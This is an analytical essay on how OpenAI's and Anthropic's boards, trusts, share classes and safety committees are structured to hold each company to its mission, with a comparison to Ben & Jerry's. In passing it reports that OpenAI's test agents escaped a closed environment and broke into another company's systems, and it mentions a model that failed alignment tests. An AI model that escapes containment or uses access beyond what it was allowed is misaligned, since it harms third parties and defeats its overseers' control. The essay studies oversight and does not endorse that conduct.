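Suppose the company in our example had 700 employees who together owned 30% of it. Delay leaves the company $1.5bn worse off on average than release, so delaying would cost the employees $450m, or about $640,000 each. They could easily have more influence than a board that held no shares and owed a duty only to strangers.

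OpenAI's lawyers called it an "outrageous claim" that the staff had backed Altman only for the money, and said there was no evidence for it. Campbell certainly didn't sign for money. Sutskever voted to fire Altman even though he too held shares, which were worth about $7bn by May 2026 according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The Harvard chapter admits that its account of the five days is partly speculation. Employees may have been loyal to Altman, frightened for their jobs and keen to sell their shares all at once, and the theory holds as long as selling shares mattered to enough of them.

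The chapter suggests paying staff in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record. But safety is hard to measure, and a researcher who will receive shares in three years will not worry much about a disaster twenty years away. Another idea is to raise money with bonds that the company doesn't have to repay if it keeps its social promises, and to pay staff in cash. Few investors want such bonds, and startups have little cash.

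### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6bn from investors. According to Ebrahim, the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company with no caps on profit. In December 2024 it announced a plan to do so, under which a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites reports that the nonprofit would have received a stake worth about $30bn, or roughly 9% to 19% of the company. The nonprofit would have held these shares for income instead of controlling the company.

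This is what amoral drift predicts, but the pressure came from a different source than the Harvard chapter suggests. The chapter describes traditional shareholders as a virtually nonexistent threat to OpenAI's mission. In 2024 the demands came from investors whose money OpenAI had not yet received. Investors in 2019 had accepted a warning that they were almost donors, but by 2024 OpenAI needed much more money, and new investors could refuse those terms.

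OpenAI's directors had a serious argument for the change. Their lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure, while Google planned to spend $75bn and Meta up to $65bn on AI in a single year. They could argue that if OpenAI fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would build AGI instead. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the board sincerely put humanity first or had drifted, because either kind of board could believe this, make the same decision and give the same reason. A price for control would have helped them somewhat. In February 2025 Musk's group offered $97.4bn for control of the nonprofit's assets, more than three times the value of the stake reported a month earlier. OpenAI called the bid a sham by a competitor, which it may have been, but the gap still raised the question of whether the charity was getting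 enough for giving up control.

In May 2025 the board changed its mind, and OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. According to the lawyers' letter, the directors decided this after consulting civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. Amoral drift alone does not predict this reversal, since investors had asked for a conventional company and no shareholder had asked for the nonprofit to stay in control.

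The attorneys general had much more influence over the restructuring than over the firing. In 2023 the staff forced the board to back down within five days, far less time than a lawsuit takes. The restructuring took most of a year, and going ahead over the objections of the two attorneys general, who regulated the charity, would have been risky. They could delay it even though they had never appointed a director.

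The investors still got much of what they wanted, because the May plan abolished the caps on their profits. Not For Private Gain warned that the nonprofit might also have less control than before. The new company's directors would have a duty to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, whoever elected them. If the nonprofit fired them for choosing money over the mission, their replacements would have the same duty and might make the same choice. The attorneys general would also lose some of their power, because they supervise the charity and not the business. They won changes on some of these points before agreeing in October 2025 not to oppose the restructuring.

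## OpenAI's two boards since October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring on condition that a charity kept control of the business. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation. Each has its own board, though most of the Foundation's directors sit on both. The company's new board has to put the mission ahead of profit only on safety and security, whereas the old nonprofit board had to do so in every decision.

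### Ownership and control

Most of the terms are in a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured nearly the same terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", though she is elected by the voters of a state of about a million people.

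OpenAI Group's ordinary shares give their holders a claim on the company's value. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of them, worth about $130bn, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds all the Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board. Bracy belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, unions and funders that has criticized the restructuring.

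Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot elect OpenAI Group's directors. They can take part in removing a director by a two-thirds vote, but cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain. The Foundation then chooses the replacement. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares, including some of Microsoft's. Removing directors this way would be slow and difficult, but investors might still threaten it.

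The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation must also give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.

The Foundation's power over individual products belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, Sam Altman was a member and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Under the memorandum, the company needs the committee's approval for its actions on safety and security. The committee can demand changes to an AI model or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the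 information it gets.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| When the mission comes first | Always | On safety and security |
| The charity's financial stake | Everything above the profit caps, plus a stake reported at about 2% | 26% and a right to more shares later |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit, and Microsoft has no rights to it | The company, though the committee can stop a release |
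| What the attorneys general can enforce | The law on charities | The law on charities and the terms OpenAI agreed to |

### What the charity got in return

When the deal closed, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that it simplified OpenAI's structure and gave the charity, the OpenAI Foundation, a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The Foundation can spend more as the company's value rises. It promised $25bn for curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI, but set no date.

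The Foundation gave up its right to everything above the profit caps, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI succeeded. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, argued that a deal at fair market value would have left it with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI points to the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Delaware hired its own financial adviser to examine the deal, and both OpenAI and Bonta relied on the deal being fair to the charity. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it was, because OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps or the number of shares the warrant could bring.

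The Foundation has become very rich but has spent little so far. It gave away $7.6m in 2024, and in March 2026 it pledged $1bn over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By September its stake was worth close to $200bn. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the legal 5% rule would require a private foundation of that size to spend about $10bn a year, but OpenAI's Foundation is not subject to that rule.

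### Two duties for one board

On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its mission, as directors of any Delaware public benefit corporation do. On safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, where Delaware law lets a company limit its board's powers.

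Suppose the company in our example is OpenAI Group. If the launch is an ordinary business decision, the board may release the product or delay it, provided it has weighed the strangers' losses. If it is a safety decision, the board may not count the $1.5bn that shareholders would gain from release. The directors may still consider what the company could do for humanity with that money, but to justify release on that ground, they would have to believe it would do more than $4.5bn of good, or more than three dollars of good for every dollar.

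The test is demanding only because the example assumes that customers lose nothing by waiting and that no rival sells the same product. Directors of a real AI company can sincerely believe that patients will die if a product is delayed, or that a less careful competitor will take the lead. The rule bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests, but it does not prevent them from being too optimistic about their own company.

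Alnoor Ebrahim, the professor who noticed that OpenAI's tax return no longer mentioned safety, told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission explicitly mentions it. But Delaware's attorney general described the mission as including the safe development of AGI, and a binding rule about safety decisions probably matters more than a mention of safety in a mission statement.

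The Foundation's finances also give it a reason to hurry. An early release would bring it 26% of the $1.5bn, or $390m. Its warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. A conscientious director would see that $390m for grants is much less than $4.5bn of harm, but the comparison would be harder if the engineers could not tell whether the risk was 1% or 0.05%.

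### Who decides what counts as safety

Much depends on which duty applies, but outsiders do not know exactly when each one does. According to Bracy, the company's certificate does not define "safety and security". Under the memorandum, the term includes everything the committee's members decide in that role, and the committee oversees the processes by which OpenAI develops and releases models. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and the company and in a board resolution of September 2024, neither of which OpenAI had published when Not For Private Gain reviewed its record in September 2026.

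The company's managers probably decide first whether a launch is a safety matter, because they choose which matters to send to the committee. The committee can then treat a launch as a safety matter by taking it up. If the committee and the company disagreed, the Foundation's board could replace the company's directors. Bonta could also take the dispute to a court in San Francisco, which has jurisdiction over the memorandum.

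A board vote on whether to release a product with a known 1% risk of disaster would almost certainly be a safety decision. Other decisions that affect the same risk are harder to classify.

| Decision | Likely duty |
|---|---|
| Release the product now or delay it | Mission only |
| Keep testing a model that has misbehaved | Mission only |
| Cut the budget of the engineers who estimate risks | Unclear |
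| Sell the technology to the military | Unclear |
| Lobby against a law making companies pay for the whole of a disaster | Probably balancing |

Not For Private Gain criticized the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. Its failure to cover budget decisions is probably a bigger gap. If the company had saved $100m the year before by dismissing the engineers who wrote the estimate, its directors could have treated that as an ordinary decision and balanced the saving against the other interests. Nobody would then have known about the 1% risk, and the committee would have had no reason to stop the launch.

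### Nine directors on both boards

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all of them except Kolter also joined the company's board. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the overlap is meant to help the mission and commercial success advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance". In July 2026 it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. The memorandum required at least one more Foundation-only director within a year, and in September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. It now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

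These nine people are supposed to supervise themselves. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to remove a company director who kept voting for dangerous releases, they would need four more votes for a majority of the Foundation's board, all from people who serve with him on the company's board. When Hansmann and Thomsen scored how separate Danish foundations were from their companies, they gave credit to foundations that shared no more than two directors with their company.

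The old board knew little about the business, which is an argument for some overlap between the two boards. Directors who sit on the company's board will hear about products earlier and know its executives better. Kolter and Christiano could get the same advantage without the conflict, because they attend the company's board meetings as observers and owe a duty only to the Foundation. OpenAI could extend this arrangement to most of the Foundation's directors, but it has done no more than the memorandum requires.

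Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training may remind directors which role they are in, but it cannot do much about a director who thinks that what is good for the company is good for humanity.

### Disputes over independence

Most of the company's directors must be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the company's own board decides which relationships those are. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. Not For Private Gain still counts a majority of the directors as entangled with OpenAI's business. Vélez and Vince, for example, both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

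Critics have also collected evidence about directors' investments, much of it from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, OpenAI signed a $20bn contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7bn in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. A House committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

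A director who owns part of a supplier has not necessarily used his position to help it. Large technology investors often have stakes in companies that do business with each other, and under the law directors are expected to disclose the interest and abstain from the vote. But these investments could also affect safety decisions. A director with shares in a company that sells OpenAI chips or electricity gains when OpenAI grows quickly, even if he owns no shares in OpenAI. He would have a reason to dislike a safety delay, and nobody would think to ask him to recuse himself from the decision.

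### The committee's first year

Kolter testified at Musk's trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. His sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does its job. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The company may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee, or because they did it little harm.

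In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into another company's systems. Reviewing only finished products would have been too late to prevent this, but the committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

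The committee consists of part-time directors, and its critics found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. When lawyers at the trial asked Taylor about safety researchers at the nonprofit, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about how much that is. If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation's directors could have insisted on getting them.

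On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether models are safe to release. This meant Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had planned to set out safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain found that the company had not yet done so. In August OpenAI had announced that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

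Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee eight days later. He led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on the same problem. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that he has said the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

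The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move, since it came soon after the July incident and about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline. That may explain the timing, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have found a less critical director. Christiano understands the models well enough to question what managers tell him, though he has only one vote.

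Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained the decision. It is not publicly known whether the committee ordered it, approved it or was only told about it. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month to work on safety, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

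These decisions resemble the delay in our example, and they count against the view that OpenAI always puts growth first. They are weaker evidence about the boards. The managers may have made them without pressure from the Foundation, or because another incident would have been bad for business. A committee with the power to stop a release can also influence managers without using that power, since they may withdraw a model rather than have the committee reject it.

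### What OpenAI tells the public

OpenAI Group agreed to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, which Delaware's statute does not require. It had not published the first report by early September 2026. Not For Private Gain thought then that one was due soon, because the restructuring had closed in October 2025. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report what counts as a safety decision, when the committee had used its powers and what staff the committee had.

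The memorandum does not specify what the reports must cover beyond progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply by describing its medical research and the Foundation's grants. The public would learn more from a short list of the models the committee had delayed and its reasons for delaying them.

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and on what the assessors may publish. People who work inside the company are much more likely to come across something like the engineers' estimate than people who read its reports. But OpenAI admitted the assessors voluntarily, and the memorandum does not require it to keep doing so.

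### A share listing

OpenAI had filed its first paperwork for a share listing by July 2026, and Bracy put its possible value at up to $1tn. By September it was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation would keep control if the Class N shares survived the listing unchanged, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that they would. New investors could not elect the company's board, and its directors must ignore investors' financial interests on some questions. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the SEC to make sure OpenAI discloses this to investors.

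A stock market listing would make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance the three interests. Plaintiffs need a 2% stake in an unlisted company, which would be worth $10bn at the October 2025 valuation of $500bn. After a listing, $2m of shares would be enough. Most shareholders who sued would probably want more profit, but a few might want more safety.

The Foundation might also sell some of its shares to pay for its grants. It would then have less to gain from a quick release, but would find it harder to protect directors from removal. Other shareholders now need about 90% of the shares the Foundation does not own to remove a director. If the Foundation sold its whole stake, they would need only two thirds of the votes. They could still remove no more than a third of the board each year, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

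Employees and suppliers, who forced the old board to back down in 2023, may matter more than any of this. A listing would let employees sell their shares more easily, without waiting for occasional sales to private investors. But they would also see in the daily share price how much a delay cost them.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case tested whether anyone except an attorney general can hold OpenAI to its mission. He had given the charity about $38m in its early years, and he argued that the money was for a particular purpose, developing AI for the public's benefit through a nonprofit. He claimed that his gifts therefore created a charitable trust, which he had standing to enforce as the person who set it up. This depended on showing that his donations were more than ordinary gifts, and OpenAI denied that they came with such conditions.

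Musk also made Bonta a party to the suit. In February 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He relied on the Eleventh Amendment, which generally stops people from suing states in federal court, and argued that Musk had no claim against him.

The case went to trial in 2026 and ended in May with a finding that Musk had sued too late, so the court never decided whether Altman and the others had betrayed the charity's mission. Musk has appealed, and another court may have to decide that question if he wins. If he loses, the case will do little to clarify what OpenAI's directors owed to humanity.

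Time limits on lawsuits are sensible, since memories fade and companies need to know whether they can still be sued, but they make it harder to enforce a charity's mission when the charity abandons it gradually. At OpenAI, more than five years passed between the creation of the capped-profit company in 2019 and the plan to end nonprofit control. A donor who sued in 2019 might have been told that the charity was still in control and nothing had gone wrong, while one who waited until he was sure could have run out of time. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so he can wait longer than a donor.

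Musk was also an awkward representative of the public, because he owned a competing AI company and would have gained if OpenAI had lost. Such conflicts of interest are the usual argument for leaving the oversight of charities to the attorney general. But his suit made OpenAI's directors and executives answer questions in public, which no attorney general had done. Kolter's account of the delays, Taylor's description of the Foundation and much of the evidence about Altman's investments came out because of it. The public can't count on a rival with a grievance and enough money for a long trial, but it learned more about OpenAI's boards from this suit than it had from OpenAI.

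### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the July incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has also accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

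OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. It told CBS News that it had worked constructively with Bonta's office and tried extensively to understand the incident.

The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which Bonta could use against a company with no mission. It does not depend on whether the Foundation's directors put humanity first or whether the committee did its job. The suit may be easier to win because Bonta need not prove what directors were thinking. A victory could make OpenAI's testing safer, but it would not settle whether anyone can enforce the mission.

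Bonta could still bring such a claim. He supervises the Foundation as a charity, and he can sue OpenAI if it breaks the memorandum. Other people cannot enforce the memorandum, because only he and OpenAI are parties to it.

He would first have to learn that something was wrong. The Foundation would not have to warn him if OpenAI Group were about to release the product in our example, because the 21-day notice covers changes to the company's control, mission and headquarters but not its products. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the Foundation's directors twice a year. He might hear about the engineers' estimate before the release if one of those meetings came in time and somebody put the estimate on the agenda.

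## Anthropic's trust, its founders and the Ben and Jerry's precedent

No charity controls Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, so no attorney general supervises it as Bonta supervises the OpenAI Foundation. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can choose most of its directors. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who at Anthropic could say no if its mission and its profits conflicted. The trust is part of the answer, but since the listing the founders have been a larger part.

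### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it began its argument with externalities, the harm a company does to people outside it. The greater that potential harm, the less Anthropic expected ordinary company law to serve the public, and it thought AI might cause larger externalities than any earlier technology. Hansmann and Kraakman make a similar exception for people who have no contract with a company, though they consider it small.

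Anthropic also thought that being a PBC was not enough, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue a PBC's directors. It therefore created a trust to be a shareholder with votes and no money at stake. It expected the trust to act in extreme events, not in everyday business. For example, the trust might make sure that managers checked new models for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market.

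### A trust with no beneficiaries

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee who neglects them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees must pursue an aim instead of looking after particular people. Its aim, which Anthropic shares, is that people should develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances this aim with its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people it affects. OpenAI's old nonprofit board had a stricter duty to put the mission first.

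The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their own successors, who serve one-year terms. Trustees have no financial stake in the company. By October 2026 the only original trustee left was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

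The trust is meant to benefit everyone, but members of the public have no right to enforce its purpose. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. If the trustees ignored the public to please investors, only the company and its investors could sue them. The trust is probably not a charity, because its purpose includes shareholders' financial interests, so an attorney general is unlikely to step in.

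### Four seats out of seven

The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It gained these seats gradually, and Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dated the majority to April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

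The majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four seats, resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). That left three directors in the trust's seats: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive break a tie. So although the trust controlled the board on paper, Dario Amodei would have won if the two groups had disagreed about a launch that autumn.

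Filling the fourth seat would fix that weakness, but the trust would still have only indirect influence. Its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive. They would have to elect directors willing to do so.

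Anthropic must warn the trust before taking certain steps. As examples, loops lists handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and a transfer of most of the company's shares, but not launching a product.

Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" if a single holder elects most of its board, as Anthropic's trust does. Controlled companies are exempt from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the committee that nominates directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell.

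### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's five classes of shares mostly separate voting rights from rights to profits. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes | Never |
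| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No | When too few founders remain |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few special matters | No | With Class F |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No | No fixed date |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes | Becomes Class A if sold to an unconnected buyer |

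Anthropic's Class N has nothing in common with OpenAI's except the letter, since OpenAI's Class N shares elect its whole board.

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can usually direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot agree, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The Class F share's weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues new shares, so they do not dilute it. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders generally cannot change the result of any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

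The founders own much less of the company than they control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, or about 1.7 billion together. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies that the founders own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of his or her stake. Lichtenberg calculates that founders could give away 98% and keep their voting power, because the Class F share's votes do not depend on that stake. A founder may also still vote some shares after they belong to a charity. Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

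Founder control ends 450 days after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 days in a row, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without paying for it, and the employees' Class E shares disappear at the same time. The trust keeps its power to choose four directors, and the Class A holders elect the other three. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so investors could not replace all three of theirs at once.

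### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained board seats.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post written well before the listing, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders opposed. Trustees who know that investors can abolish their powers may avoid decisions that would provoke them, in which case investors never need to act. This was hard to judge because the relevant contracts were private. When loops read the certificate in October 2026, it contained no way to override the trust, so the mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A voting agreement, also private, might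 have told the trust whom to appoint.

The prospectus for the listing changed who can override the trust. Mowshowitz concluded on his blog, thezvi, that the founders and employees can overrule it by acting together. Employees share in this power through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity.

Investors can no longer overrule the trust by themselves. The founders' single share carries just over half of the general votes, so shareholders voting together cannot reach a supermajority without it, and Amazon's and Google's Class N shares carry no general votes. The founders, who include the chief executive and the president, are therefore best placed to overrule the trust that is supposed to oversee them.

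How far this weakens the trust depends on how many employees must agree. If a bare majority of their votes were enough, four founders and some loyal staff could provide it. Requiring nine tenths of the votes would make the trust much safer.

In 2023, OpenAI employees had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back. If Anthropic's trustees replaced the board and the new directors fired Dario Amodei, his staff could help the founders reverse it by voting. Weighting employees' votes by what they have pledged to give away is a sensible precaution against amoral drift, because people who have promised away most of their shares gain less from a high share price. But employees would still be choosing between the people who hired them and an outside body most of them have never met.

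The override may end when the founders leave. Class E and Class F end together, and if nothing replaces them, the trustees will then be much harder to overrule than they are now. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owner

The trust's designers had few precedents for a guardian inside a profitable company owned by someone else. The best known is Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, which the consumer goods company Unilever bought for $326m in 2000. Ben & Jerry's founders had built the business around social causes, so the sale agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity, while Unilever ran the finances and operations. Most directors chose their own successors, and Unilever appointed only a few.

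In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories when its Israeli licensee's contract ran out at the end of 2022. Unilever said the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. Anuradha Mittal, chair of the brand's independent board, complained that the board had not agreed to this. Several American states with laws against boycotts of Israel sold their Unilever investments or stopped buying more. The licensee, Avi Zinger, sued to keep his business.

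In June 2022 Unilever sold Zinger the brand's Israeli business, which let him keep selling in the West Bank under the Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent board sued Unilever, arguing that the sale broke the 2000 agreement. A federal judge in New York refused to block the sale because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and the two sides settled in December.

The board sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of blocking statements in support of Palestinian refugees and a ceasefire in Gaza. It later also accused Unilever of removing the brand's chief executive because of the brand's activism. Unilever rejected the accusations. Jerry Greenfield, one of the two founders, resigned in September 2025, saying that the brand had lost its independence. In December Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. New rules for the Ben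 & Jerry's board, including a nine-year limit on service, then made Mittal and two other directors ineligible. The second lawsuit had not come to trial by then.

Ben & Jerry's independent board could sue Unilever, the owner, in the company's name, which most guardians of a company's mission cannot do. The board had decided to end sales in the West Bank, and although its suit won a settlement, the ice cream stayed on sale there. Unilever controlled the money, the managers and the contracts, so it could sell the disputed business while the legal dispute was still going on. Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because it chooses most of the directors who would approve such a sale.

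The dispute also shows that a company's mission may do little to resolve disagreements about how to apply it. People who bought the ice cream because of the company's politics disagreed about Israel, and the directors who interpreted the mission did not answer to those customers or to anyone in the West Bank.

### Guardians who can override investors

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-authors argued in a 2026 paper that guardians with the power to override investors may fail both the investors and the mission. Fortune reported on the paper in June, with Ben & Jerry's as its headline example besides OpenAI and Anthropic.

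The more obvious danger is to investors, because a guardian with no financial stake loses no money if it wastes $2bn on a needless delay. Investors who expect such decisions will pay less for the shares, as they do when they expect other agency costs. If they expect the guardian's choices to cost the company 4% of its value, they will pay $96 for shares that would otherwise fetch $100.

The mission suffers partly because it needs the investors' money, as OpenAI found when new investors would not accept its profit caps. A guardian can also be wrong about the mission. A trustee who delays a medicine out of excessive caution may cause more deaths than he prevents, and nobody can correct him if he cannot be removed. Owners who cannot remove a guardian may try to get around it, as Unilever did.

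According to Fortune, Fried and his co-authors considered Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, not because Anthropic had resolved the tension between investors and the mission. The same feature had led critics to call the trust powerless.

Under Hart and Zingales's model of shareholder voting, a shareholder in our example favours delay if he cares about strangers' losses more than a third as much as he cares about the company's. Suppose that terminating the trust took 75% of the votes. The trust could then delay the product without being terminated as long as holders of just over 25% of the votes cared that much. Under a simple majority rule, it would need half of the votes on its side. A supermajority rule therefore protects trustees who are stricter than most investors, but not trustees whom nearly all investors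 think unreasonable. That seems a fair compromise if the investors know the facts.

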